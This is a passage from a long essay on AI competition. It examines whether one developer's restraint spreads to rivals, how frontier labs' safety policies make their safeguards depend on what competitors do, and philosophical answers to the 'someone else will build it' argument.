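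Sam Altman responded the same day, September 12. *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) quotes him as agreeing on the need to slow down and saying of the evaluators, "we will do the same". Elon Musk, who runs a rival AI company, wrote only "Dario is right".

Altman's reply contains an endorsement and a promise about evaluators. The endorsement is weak evidence that Amodei influenced him, because Altman might well have said something similar if Amodei had written nothing. Altman said that OpenAI had been discussing the subject for weeks. Its chief scientist had signed the July statement, and its agents had attacked Hugging Face that month. The promise is better evidence because it came within hours, concerned a specific measure, and used Amodei's phrase "employee-like access".

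Musk made no promises, though he had endorsed restraint before. In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. More than 30,000 people signed it, but no leading company paused, and Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, that July.

Donald Trump rejected slowing down on the grounds that it would help China. *Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026) reports that on September 14, two days after the essay appeared, he called the essay's premise a "sick conspiracy". Grech, writing on September 17, found that neither Altman nor Musk had defended the position since. Endorsements that require no action are also easy to abandon when they become inconvenient.

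Antitrust law makes a joint slowdown harder to arrange, because competitors who agree to limit what they produce may violate it. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei wants a waiver so that American companies can coordinate. Until they get one, a company can set a public example and hope that others follow, but negotiating with them would be legally risky.

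### Evaluators, auditors and a six-week delay

Anthropic has at least partly kept its promise about evaluators. Amodei wrote in November that the company had begun working with them. He noted that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with Trump on September 29, recommended similar steps for the whole industry. On December 3, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

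The industry has moved towards outside scrutiny since Amodei's essay, but the Accord makes his influence harder to identify. If OpenAI admits evaluators in January, it may be keeping Altman's promise to match Anthropic or meeting a commitment to the White House. Anthropic's example may also have influenced the White House. The clearest sign of direct influence would be another company giving evaluators more access than the Accord calls for, as Anthropic has promised to do.

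None of this slows anyone down by itself, but it could make a slowdown possible later. Evaluators inside a company could confirm that it had stopped a training run, so its rivals wouldn't have to take its word for it. This matters in the repeated game, where B holds back only because A would notice if B raced. Evaluators could also make Irving's limited pause more practical by giving a company better evidence about whether others had followed.

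Anthropic's delay of its next model is a stronger test of whether restraint spreads, because it is a real sacrifice. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. Amodei revealed the delay only at the end of November, so rivals had little opportunity to respond before December. If a rival postpones an already scheduled training run and gives Anthropic's delay as a reason, premise 4 will look much weaker.

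A delay at another company does not by itself show that one developer's restraint caused it. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 only 16 days after Amodei's September essay, but it would have had to deal with the model's poor safety results whatever Amodei had written.

### Should a country go first?

People are having the same argument about the United States and China. Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project propose a national version of Irving's limited pause. They want the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then to try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. The United States would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as it could without losing the race.

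Amodei disagrees. According to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026), he wrote on December 6 that the American industry should pause only as part of a global move that includes China. He put the chances of China joining at "very low" but added that "we should try".

People often confuse a proposal for a joint pause with a proposal to pause first. In Alexander's earlier dialogue *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, one speaker keeps objecting that China would race ahead, although the other is proposing a pause for both countries. That objection does apply to Lifland's plan, at least for the first few months. The secret Soviet biological weapons program showed that this danger is real.

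But Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons had no end date, and the treaty that followed had no inspectors. An American pause on AI development that ended after three months unless China had matched it, with inspections on both sides, would risk at most about three months of the American lead. It would also test Amodei's doubt that China would be willing to join. Chinese leaders have little reason to prove him wrong while American companies continue to race.

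## How do AI companies' safety policies respond to rivals who carry on?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all state in their safety policies that their own precautions may depend on what other developers do. Anthropic's policy has changed the most. The company first promised to pause on its own, but later promised to pause only under certain conditions that depend on other developers.

### From a promise to pause to version 3.0

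Under the Responsible Scaling Policy that Anthropic published in September 2023, the company would pause development and deployment if a model was about to reach a dangerous level of capability before the required safeguards were ready.

The first version of Anthropic's safety policy made little allowance for rivals. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organization GovAI, point out that it let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling up so recklessly that it would probably cause an imminent global catastrophe unless stopped. The second version, from October 2024, was much broader. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then also press the US government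 to regulate.

METR had suggested an escape clause of this kind in 2023, when it first proposed that companies adopt scaling policies. Under the clause, a developer that carried on because of its rivals would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it was using it and that its own scaling was no longer safe.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety policy, released on February 24, 2026, dropped the promise to pause. Whatever its rivals do, Anthropic will keep at least its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons, publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and publish a list of safety goals. It recommends that every frontier developer make a strong argument, at each threshold, that its systems won't cause a catastrophe. For the more dangerous thresholds, that would probably mean protecting models from theft by states. Anthropic does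 not promise to meet this standard alone.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) makes the replacement argument that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the world could end up "less safe", because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and responsible ones could no longer do safety research. Anthropic adds that this has not happened yet. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

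The first half of this argument is weaker than the second. If Anthropic paused, the fastest remaining developer would set the pace, and that developer might not have the weakest protections. The second half depends on how long the pause lasts. A company that stopped training for a few weeks could still use its staff and existing models for safety research.

But the old policy might have required a much longer pause. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the next thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to protect the models from state-backed attackers by then unless Anthropic paused, potentially for years, or slowed down about as much. A company that stopped for years would probably lose most of its influence over how others build AI.

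### When does Anthropic still promise to delay?

An appendix to the policy has a table setting out what Anthropic will do in three situations. The first two rows apply only to "highly capable" models. Anthropic uses that label if a model could replace the company's entire research staff at a cost within a factor of five of the staff's own, or if automated research seems to have doubled the pace of AI progress.

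| What Anthropic knows about its rivals | What it promises |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that none will soon have a highly capable model, when Anthropic has one or is about to | To delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that all those who have such a model, or soon will, can make that argument | To delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs, as far as it can tell |
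| Strong evidence that one has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at no greater cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
| At least one is close behind without strong safeguards, or Anthropic can't tell | No promise to delay |

The last row, which follows from the others but is not in the appendix, may describe the usual situation. If the top American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, as Amodei wrote in November, Anthropic will seldom have clear evidence that nobody else is close. One careless rival is enough to rule out the second row. Anthropic also concedes in the appendix that it often won't have the information to tell which situation it is in.

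Anthropic has revised the policy four times since. Version 3.1, in April, made explicit that the company may pause even when the policy doesn't require it. The company's delay of its next model in November seems to be an example, since none of the promises in the table obviously required it. Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, request outside reviews of the risk reports. Version 3.3 redefined the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons.

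Version 3.4, which took effect on July 8, matters more for delay. Anthropic decided that the threshold would not be crossed if AI tools made research twice as fast as it would be without them, but other obstacles grew and kept overall progress at its old pace. Neither promise to delay would then apply unless a model could also replace the whole research staff. Anthropic reasons that a steady trend may well continue, and that the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement. But research that depends heavily on AI could be dangerous at a steady pace too, because models would be doing much of the work that people need to check.

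Anthropic must also explain any decision to continue because of its rivals. If it judges that the industry as a whole is imposing a high risk, and justifies continuing partly by arguing that its own models add relatively little, its risk report must compare its models and safeguards with its competitors' and describe its efforts to warn the public and encourage regulation. If that argument plays a major role, the board and the Trust must both approve the report. Anthropic has also promised to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if its marginal risk is small. The policy is therefore better than most, because it uses both of the baselines that marginal risk requires.

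### Did an unconditional promise become conditional?

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz accuses Anthropic of abandoning many commitments, including one not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous. Karnofsky answers that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that the policy always had language about rivals who did not make similar commitments. He admits that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic had bound itself to pause even if its rivals carried on, and he holds the company responsible for that impression.

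Anthropic's promise was always conditional, but in 2023 the exception was so narrow that people could reasonably ignore it. The exception became significant in October 2024, sixteen months before most of the complaints. Critics who date the change to version 3.0 of its policy therefore put it too late, but they are right that Anthropic let people go on believing in the stronger promise.

Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors didn't have similar ones. Under version 3.0, it starts from weaker safeguards and will add the stronger ones if competitors do or if it has a clear lead. Both policies make restraint conditional, but a company without evidence about its rivals had to hold back under the old policy and may go ahead under the new one.

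Karnofsky defends the change mainly by arguing that the old promise did not fit the evidence companies actually get. In May 2025, Anthropic activated stronger protections because it could no longer show that its models' biological risk was low. More than nine months later, after a large randomized trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He expects this uncertainty to last a long time, and thinks a company that stopped during it would seem to be raising a false alarm. He thinks pausing alone to warn others could someday be the best option, but he does not think Anthropic should commit to it in advance.

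He also argues that the old policy distorted Anthropic's judgment of risk. If admitting that a model has crossed a threshold means a ruinous pause, a company has a strong incentive to find that it hasn't. On February 10, 2026, two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating AI research. It added that ruling this out confidently was getting harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Nothing suggests that the incentive changed Anthropic's conclusion, but such an incentive would distort subjective judgments the most.

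The argument about incentives is the better of the two. The gray zone is also a problem for the new policy. Both promises to delay now require clear evidence about other companies' models, and a company that can't get such evidence about its own models is unlikely to get it about theirs.

Williams and Freund disliked Anthropic's update at first but came to see it more favorably. They think Anthropic could have kept its promise and fallen behind, kept it and later used the escape clause, or dropped it openly, and that dropping it openly was best. They also see drawbacks. A pause would have been a credible sign of danger, and a report that calls the risk unacceptable while defending the release will not get the same reaction. Other companies might copy the weaker promises without the new reports. They also argue that Anthropic's own reasoning, that no company can act alone, means it should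 be pushing harder for regulation.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's rule resembles Anthropic's old one in that it starts from strict requirements and lets the company relax them. The company's *Preparedness Framework* bars the release of a model with "High" capability until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk, and a model with "Critical" capability also requires safeguards during development. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) adds that OpenAI may adjust these requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

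OpenAI attached four conditions to the clause. It must first rigorously confirm that the risk has really changed, and say publicly that it is making an adjustment. It must also judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and still keep its safeguards at a more protective level. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that the clause drew criticism from the start.

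Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on August 18 that OpenAI was rewriting the framework because models were reaching the critical thresholds it describes. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated September 1, still used the existing framework to classify Astra as the company's first model with Critical capability in cybersecurity.

Google DeepMind gave itself more discretion. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, it described some safeguards as recommendations for the industry, because they would protect society only if all relevant developers adopted them. It added that its own adoption of the framework might depend on whether others did something similar. It didn't specify what a rival would have to do for Google to relax its safeguards, or whether Google would announce the change.

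OpenAI's clause is the most carefully drafted of these. It applies only when a rival has released a system, whereas Anthropic's 2024 clause could apply when a rival was on track to reach a threshold. Meta's old "uniquely enable" threshold let the company use a rival's model as an excuse without announcing anything.

### Three companies and one defection

Suppose companies A, B and C each have an independent 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe with full safeguards and a 20 percent chance without them. C drops its safeguards to save money. The saving could be large. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's new monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the models it monitors. The total risk now depends on how A and B respond.

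| Response of A and B | Total risk |
|---|---|
| None needed, because C keeps its safeguards | 5.9% |
| Both keep full safeguards | 23.2% |
| Both relax to a fixed minimum, with a 5% risk each | 27.8% |
| Both relax but stay slightly safer than C, at 18% each | 46.2% |
| Both match C | 48.8% |

C's decision adds 17 percentage points by itself. If A and B match C, they add another 26, so most of the increase comes from companies that were only responding to C. Staying only slightly "more protective" than C achieves little.

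OpenAI's condition about overall risk would prevent this if the company applied it strictly. If A alone matched C, overall risk would rise from 23 to 37 percent, which is a meaningful increase. As with marginal risk, C's system might justify weaker safeguards against misuse, but it would almost never justify weaker safeguards against loss of control, so a company that treats the two dangers alike will relax its safeguards too much.

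Clauses like these also make the least careful company more important. Suppose each of the three has a 10 percent chance per year of dropping its safeguards for reasons of its own. If the companies act independently, the chance that all three drop them in the same year is 0.1 percent. If the other two follow whichever company goes first, the chance rises to 27 percent. With a dozen such companies, roughly the number that Williams and Freund count as having safety frameworks, it would be 72 percent.

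A mistake can also start the process. If A wrongly believes that B has weakened its safeguards, A may weaken its own. B then has a reason to do the same, and if it does, A's belief becomes true. Restoring the safeguards is harder, because each company can now cite the others to justify its own conduct, and C would have to restore its safeguards while two rivals operated without them.

OpenAI's rule can unravel after a good start, whereas Anthropic's current rule may never take effect if no company starts with strong safeguards. If all three companies adopt Anthropic's rule when they are close together and none can yet make a strong safety argument, none has promised to delay. Even if A then develops strong safeguards, B is free to go ahead because C hasn't. The rule binds C only once A and B both have strong safeguards, so two of the three companies must act without any obligation before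 the third has one.

### Making the promises harder to escape

A fixed minimum standard, or floor, limits how far a company's safeguards can fall. In the example, a floor that holds each company's risk to 5 percent cuts the damage done by A and B from 26 points to less than 5. Anthropic already has one, having promised to keep its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons whatever its rivals do. Williams and Freund suggest others that would burden a company fairly little, such as minimum spending on its safety goals or a rule that the board must approve any release above a certain level of capability. A floor has to be low enough that the company will keep to it under pressure, or it will be abandoned as the promise to pause was.

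Public notice helps if it comes early enough. OpenAI promises to acknowledge an adjustment, but a company that announces one on the day it takes effect gives its rivals an excuse to follow without giving them time to object. With 30 days' warning, a rival could show that the company had misread the rival's safeguards, or could restore them. The notice should also give an end date, so that the company has to justify any extension instead of waiting for everyone else to become careful first.

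Both kinds of clause depend on knowing how good other companies' safeguards are, so someone outside the companies needs to check. If half of the apparent defections in the earlier example were false alarms that evaluators could expose, the yearly chance of a general collapse would fall from 27 to 14 percent. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would examine its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. METR has also reviewed Anthropic's risk report. An evaluator with access to several companies could tell each one whether the others' safeguards were comparable without revealing secrets, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has made its clause depend on such a finding.

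Anthropic's rule would also work better if rivals' promises could trigger it. The company waits for strong evidence that competitors already have strong safeguards, so one company has to act first. None would have to if companies A, B and C each signed a promise to delay that took effect only once all three had signed. This would work especially well if the same evaluator checked all three. Antitrust law might be an obstacle to such an agreement.

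Both Anthropic and OpenAI now say they want common rules. Anthropic thinks it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are good enough. On November 30, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared safety standards and limits on how far AI's abilities exceed people's. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes the proposal as requiring developers to have safeguards in place before each step up. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary, the first check would concern how well people can monitor a model, but OpenAI has not set the threshold or explained how a company would pass. Until it does,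 rivals can't tell whether OpenAI has kept to the standard, so they can't safely make their own restraint depend on it.

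## Does "someone else will" justify building it?

A policy that lets a company relax its safeguards because a rival has done so relies on the old excuse that someone else will do it anyway. The philosopher Bernard Williams gave the best-known example in 1973. George has a new doctorate in chemistry, poor health, small children and no job. An older colleague can get him a post in a laboratory that works on chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. If he refuses, the laboratory will carry on, and the post will go to a chemist who has no such scruples and will probably push the research along faster. Williams thought that a utilitarian, who judges acts only by their results, would have to say that George should obviously accept, and he doubted that this was the right answer.

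George's colleague is arguing "better us than them", because the other chemist is keener. Jonathan Glover discussed the plain "someone else will" argument two years later, in *It makes no difference whether or not I do it* (1975). The scientist in his example agrees that it would be better if his country did no such research but says, correctly, that somebody else will do it if he doesn't. Glover points out that a hired killer or a police torturer could say the same, since someone will always take the job.

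So premise 5, that my stopping makes no difference, can't generally justify my going ahead. Otherwise a killer would be allowed to shoot whenever his client had a second gunman waiting. Explaining what is wrong with the inference is harder, especially for people who think only results matter. We can compare their answers by applying them to the developer in the earlier arithmetic, who has four rivals. Each of the five systems is 90 percent likely to be catastrophic. The developer's exit lowers the total risk by 0.009 percentage points, so premise 5 is very nearly true.

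### What if everyone did that?

Glover thinks that asking "what if everyone did that?" doesn't answer a scientist who says someone else will take the weapons job if he doesn't. The results would be terrible if every scientist worked on weapons, but this scientist can describe his act more fully, as taking a weapons job that an equally good scientist would otherwise take. If everyone in his position did that, there would be no more weapons research than before. Glover, who takes this argument from the philosopher David Lyons, adds that ignoring what others will actually do can be disastrous. A country that asks only what would happen if every country disarmed might disarm alone and be destroyed.

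He thinks arguments from side effects are more promising. The scientist could look for more useful research, which the other candidates might not bother to do. If he refuses on principle, he may influence his colleagues, and he can campaign against weapons research without looking like a hypocrite. If he takes the job and secretly works as slowly as he can, he may find it hard to keep the dishonesty out of the rest of his life.

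An AI developer's side effects are much larger. Instead of building, it could spend its money and staff on detecting pandemics, or on safety research that doesn't need a frontier model. Premise 5 concerns only the catastrophe, so even someone who cares only about results needs to know what the developer would do instead before concluding that building is permissible.

But side effects can also favor taking the job. Glover imagines an obscure scientist with a large family and almost no chance of other work. Similarly, an AI company could point to the diseases its models might help cure. If an act makes no difference once all its effects are counted, then on Glover's view it isn't wrong, according to Pomona College's teaching summary *Making No Difference* (2021).

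### Acts that together do harm

Suppose two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him. Neither shot leaves him worse off than he would have been without it. In *Five mistakes in moral mathematics*, a chapter of *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) held that each shot can still be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm him. To exclude bystanders, he defined the group responsible as the smallest one whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently.

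If all five developers' systems turn out to be catastrophic, each of the five acted wrongly under Parfit's principle, even though one developer's exit would have achieved almost nothing. The principle works less well for George. Parfit's definition applies the but-for test to a group instead of a person, and George isn't a group of one by this definition because the weapons research would go ahead without him. The other chemist hasn't done anything yet and will step in only if George refuses, so adding him to the group helps only if being ready to take a job counts as a way of acting. The principle therefore applies clearly to rivals who are already building, but not to a developer whose replacement is still waiting, which is the situation that "someone else will" describes best.

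Parfit later gave up the view. In *What We Together Do*, a rough draft from 1988, he wrote that "the mistake was mine" and that we never need to appeal to the effects of what we together do.

The 1984 chapter also has an example in which "someone else will" is a good argument. A hundred miners are trapped, and it takes the weight of four people to raise the lift that will save them. I could be the fourth, or I could go elsewhere and save ten other people by myself while a fifth person takes my place at the lift. If I credited myself with a quarter of the hundred lives, I would stay, and the ten would die. I should obviously go. The example shows that having a replacement can free someone to do good elsewhere, but it would take a further argument to justify doing harm on the same grounds.

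### A small chance of being decisive

Shelly Kagan tries to explain what is wrong with joining in without appealing to groups. *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism* (Budolfson, 2018) quotes a passage in which he imagines buying a chicken from a butcher. One purchase probably won't change how many chickens farms raise, but every so often a purchase triggers a larger order. If every hundredth purchase leads to an order for a hundred more chickens, each buyer has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a hundred chickens to suffer. The expected effect is one chicken per purchase, the same as the average.

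Budolfson objects that we often know enough to see that the expected effect is much smaller than the average effect. In his example, Richard prints 20,000 paper T-shirts every month and sells between 14,000 and 16,000. If he sold more than 18,000 in a month, he would print 25,000 the next. A customer who knows this can be practically certain that buying one more shirt won't cause Richard to print any more. The unsold shirts act as a buffer, and Budolfson argues that real supply chains have reliable buffers too, even if they are smaller.

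For the developer at 90 percent, its four dangerous rivals are also a buffer. Its exit removes about 1/2,200 as much risk as the average of 20 points per developer. Budolfson is right that we can learn almost nothing from the average about what one developer can achieve.

But Kagan's method still works if we use the right probability. If the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people, a difference of 0.009 percentage points in its probability amounts to 720,000 expected deaths. No company's profits could justify that. The effect is small only compared with the rest of the danger. Dismissing it for that reason is the mistake Glover describes in people who think that saving one life doesn't matter because a famine will kill millions.

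Such a small probability is easy to outweigh. If staying gave the developer a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding and spreading a fix that made all five systems safe, staying would be slightly better than leaving. Nobody can estimate a chance like that accurately enough, so an optimistic founder and a pessimistic critic could both use Kagan's method and reach opposite conclusions. If an equally dangerous newcomer is certain to replace the developer at once, the expected effect is zero and Kagan has no objection to building, apart from side effects.

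*When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020), a blog post replying to Budolfson, argues that if buffers make one person's restraint pointless, they usually make a group's restraint pointless too, unless the group is large enough to exhaust the buffer. On that view, what individuals ought to do doesn't conflict with what the group ought to do. That may be true of shoppers, because a boycott rarely attracts enough of them to exhaust the buffer. But there are few frontier developers, and they know each other. Two exits would remove only about 0.1 points of risk, whereas five would remove all of it, so the case for one developer leaving alone does differ from the case for all five leaving together.

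### Helping without making a difference

In *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, Nefsky (2023) discusses an example of Parfit's in which ten thousand people can each pour a pint of water into a cart for ten thousand thirsty men in the desert. One pint gives each man an extra drop, too little for him to notice. Nefsky thinks adding a pint can still help, because an act can make progress towards an outcome without changing which outcome occurs.

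An act can add something without helping, though. In another of Nefsky's examples, two starving hikers find a vending machine that sells granola bars for four dollars and gives no change. One passer-by puts in five dollars and another puts in ten, which buys three bars. A third has only a quarter. Adding it would make her part of the group in a sense, but it would be useless.

Whether a developer's exit is more like the pint or the quarter depends on whether the outcome is still open. Nefsky contrasts the water cart with a version in which a perfectly reliable machine will fill the cart whatever anyone gives. She regards the outcome as already settled in that version, and also in George's case, because Williams stipulates that someone else will do the research. Stopping could therefore be a real step towards safety if a developer's rivals might yet stop too, but it is like giving the quarter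 if they are certain to carry on.

Nefsky's account of helping therefore can't explain why George should refuse, and she doesn't claim that it can. She thinks there is a separate problem about why people should avoid causing inevitable harm. For example, in Parfit's case of a thousand torturers who each turn a dial by an imperceptible amount, she thinks even the last torturer has some reason not to turn it.

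Gunnemyr and Touborg (2022), in *Reasons for action*, object that Nefsky's account gives people too many reasons, since there is nearly always some possible situation in which an act would help. In their example, you and Sally are on opposite sides of a wall in a game show. You each win a million dollars if you both raise a hand or both keep your hands down. Sally raises hers. Keeping yours down could have helped if she had kept hers down, so Nefsky's account implies that you had a reason to keep it down, even though doing so would have cost you both the prize.

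Their own account concerns how secure an outcome is, meaning roughly how many people would have to choose differently to change it. Suppose a lake's ecosystem will collapse if two or more of three boat owners use a toxic paint, and all three use it. If you had used the safe paint, the lake would still have died, but saving it would have required only one more person to switch instead of two. On this account, that gave you a reason to use the safe paint. If you had no such reason, neither did the other owners, even though together you could have saved the lake.

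If each of five developers' systems would be catastrophic, all five developers have to stop to save everyone, and once one stops, only four more need to. Each developer therefore has a reason to stop even if the other four will certainly carry on, as long as they could choose not to. Premise 4 is a prediction about what rivals will do, which doesn't imply that they have no choice.

Gunnemyr and Touborg acknowledge that their conclusion depends on which possibilities you consider. If you treat the other boat owners' choices as fixed, you have no reason to buy the safe paint. They argue for considering everyone's options, but treating others' choices as fixed seems more natural when you are deciding what to do about people who won't be persuaded. They also mention the philosopher Fanciullo's version of the water cart, in which 9,999 mechanisms replace the other people, and where he found it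 somewhat less clear that adding a pint could help. An executive who talks about the AI race as if nobody could stop it is treating rivals like those mechanisms, which makes it easy to forget that they are also people who could stop.

The larger problem is that the account leaves the strength of the reason unspecified. A developer needs to know whether its reason to stop outweighs the loss of thousands of jobs or of its products' benefits. If nobody else ever stops, cutting the number of further exits needed from five to four leaves the world no better off.

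### Rules about taking part

Some people think it is wrong to work on weapons like these, whatever anyone else does. Glover discusses a principle he takes from the Russian novelist Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn, who said that a brave person refuses to take part in lies even if lies come to rule the world. George can refuse on that principle without pretending that his refusal will prevent anything.

Glover objects that a list of forbidden acts would be very long and that nobody has explained how to choose what goes on it. Rules about complicity, which means contributing to someone else's wrong, have a similar difficulty. Katz argues that a purchase can contribute causally to a company's wrongdoing, and so make the buyer complicit, even if it makes no difference to that wrongdoing. In *The Inefficacy Objection to Deontology*, Budolfson replies that simple versions of this idea would make nearly every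 purchase wrong, because nearly everything people buy depends on oil companies that do serious harm.

This is a much better defense for an AI company's customers than for the company. Budolfson distinguishes consumers from producers, who directly do the harm. A developer that releases a catastrophic system is a producer, so if the system kills people, the developer can't claim that it only bought a product from those who did the harm.

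Budolfson would replace simple complicity with a reason that depends on how essential harm is to an act. This distinguishes George's laboratory, whose purpose is to make weapons, from an AI company that hopes its product will be harmless. A rule against the AI company's conduct would have to be about risk, perhaps that nobody may expose everyone on Earth to a large chance of death without their consent. Our developer breaks that rule because its own system has a 90 percent chance of being catastrophic, even though its exit would reduce the total risk by only 0.009 points.

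But such a rule needs a limit, because a ban on any risk at all would forbid a great deal of biology. Anyone who sets the limit at 1 percent has to explain why it isn't 5, and will probably do so by citing the benefits of AI, so the rule would still depend on results.

The five answers disagree less about our developer than about what would excuse it:

| Answer | Verdict on the developer at 90 percent | What would weaken the case for stopping |
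|---|---|---|
| Expected effect (Kagan) | It should stop, unless staying is worth more than 720,000 expected lives | Immediate replacement by an equally dangerous newcomer |
| Acts that together harm (Parfit in 1984) | Building is wrong | A replacement that acts only if the developer stops |
| Helping (Nefsky) | It has a reason to stop if its rivals might stop too | Certainty that they won't |
| Security (Gunnemyr and Touborg) | It has a reason to stop, of unknown strength | Treating its rivals' choices as fixed |
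| A rule against imposing grave risks | Building is wrong | A much lower risk from its own system |

None of them lets a developer go ahead merely because its exit would barely change the risk. If its exit would change nothing at all, most of the other reasons weaken or disappear, and the case against building rests mainly on the rule against imposing grave risks. That rule seems right when the risk is 90 percent, where the developer's conduct is closer to the hired killer's than to a shopper's. It is much less clear that the rule forbids building when the risk is 2 percent, which is roughly the position careful companies say they are in.

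### When is "better us than them" true?

If a careful company actually keeps out a careless one, a rule that forbids it to take part could lead to many deaths. In Williams's other famous example, Jim, a traveler in South America, finds soldiers about to shoot twenty captives, and they will free nineteen if he shoots one himself. Glover thinks that someone who refuses in order to keep his own conscience clear makes other people suffer for it. In the earlier example of one careful developer with a 2 percent risk and four careless rivals with 20 percent each, replacing the careful one with a fifth careless one raises the total risk by 7.4 percentage points, or about 590 million expected deaths, so a developer that was sure of those figures should stay.

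But George's laboratory has one vacancy, so he keeps the other chemist out by taking the job. The AI industry has no fixed number of companies. OpenAI's founding did not stop Google, and when former OpenAI employees who were worried about safety founded Anthropic in 2021, they too added a competitor without removing one.

A fair comparison is therefore with whoever would gain the company's staff, chips and customers, not with the most reckless developer imaginable. Suppose that when the careful developer leaves, either nobody takes its place or a careless newcomer does. Leaving then raises the total risk if the chance of a newcomer is above 10 percent, because the careful developer's 2 percent risk is a tenth of the newcomer's 20 percent. This low threshold favors staying.

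The company's effect on its rivals could easily reverse this. Rivals may rush because the company is close behind, copy its methods, or hire people it has trained. Even if a careless newcomer were certain to replace the company, staying would do no good if its presence raised each of the four rivals' risk from 20 to 24 percent. A company that makes this argument should therefore publish an estimate of how much it speeds up the race, along with its account of how much safer it is.

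Gunnemyr and Touborg hold that a reason is always a reason to do one thing rather than another. Suppose you can set a railroad switch so that a train arrives quickly, arrives slowly or derails. You have a reason to choose the slow route over derailment, but not over the fast route. In the same way, a company's reasons to build carefully rather than carelessly aren't reasons to build rather than stop, though the two are often confused. Evidence that its tests are thorough or its safeguards strong doesn't settle whether it should build at all.

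Analogies can hide the same comparison. In a reply that Pace quotes, Scott Alexander defends supporting the more careful companies by likening it to voting for the less bad political party, or to not asking Ukraine to surrender just because war is evil. In an election or a war, supporting one side directly reduces the other's chance of winning.

Pace answers with the analogy of a Mexican militia that plans to overthrow the government before the drug cartels can, and then restore democracy. He asks whether a government that has stopped the cartels should reward the militia or arrest it too. The analogy does more to show that the second group is dangerous in its own right than to answer Alexander. It is about what a government should do when it can stop everyone, whereas Alexander is worried about what the more careful side should do when nobody can. A government could be right to stop all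 the AI companies even if one of them had been right to build until then.

### Why every competitor can say it

Suppose that each of five developers believes its own system has a 2 percent risk of causing a catastrophe and its rivals' systems have 20 percent each. Each stays because it believes a careless newcomer would otherwise take its place and raise the total risk from 60 percent to 67. But if all five are wrong about themselves and every system has a 20 percent risk, the total is already the 67 percent they were trying to prevent. They could have avoided the whole risk by stopping together.

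Several companies can each honestly believe they are the safest. A company knows its own precautions in detail and learns about its rivals mainly from their incidents, so it will tend to think itself safer than they are. If five companies each claim to be the safest, at least four are wrong, and an outsider who knew nothing else would give each claim at most a one in five chance of being right.

Buterin's objection in *Contra Scott on SURA*, which draws on the golden rule and Kant, is that people should treat others in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same. Glover's scientist could escape a test like this by describing his act more fully. A developer could try the same by saying it builds only because it is safer than its replacement. If only the developers for which that was true built, the world might well be safer than it is now. But developers act on what they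 believe, so the rule they can follow is to build if they think they are safer, and when everyone follows that rule, everyone builds.

Glover considers the related objection that his way of judging acts would be disastrous if it became popular, because most people give in to self-interest and don't reason subtly. He replies in part that some acts may be right only if people do them secretly, as long as such cases are rare. This reply can't help a company that publicly justifies its existence with "better us than them", because its competitors can read the argument and use it too.

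A company could guard against self-serving judgment by asking people who own no shares in it to compare it with its likely replacements. They should see the same kinds of evidence about each company and be free to publish unwelcome conclusions. The company should also say in advance what would show that its presence does more harm than good, such as rivals starting training runs earlier in response to its releases. If it can't name any result that would lead it to stop, "better us than them" isn't its real reason for building.

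### Should an employee resign?

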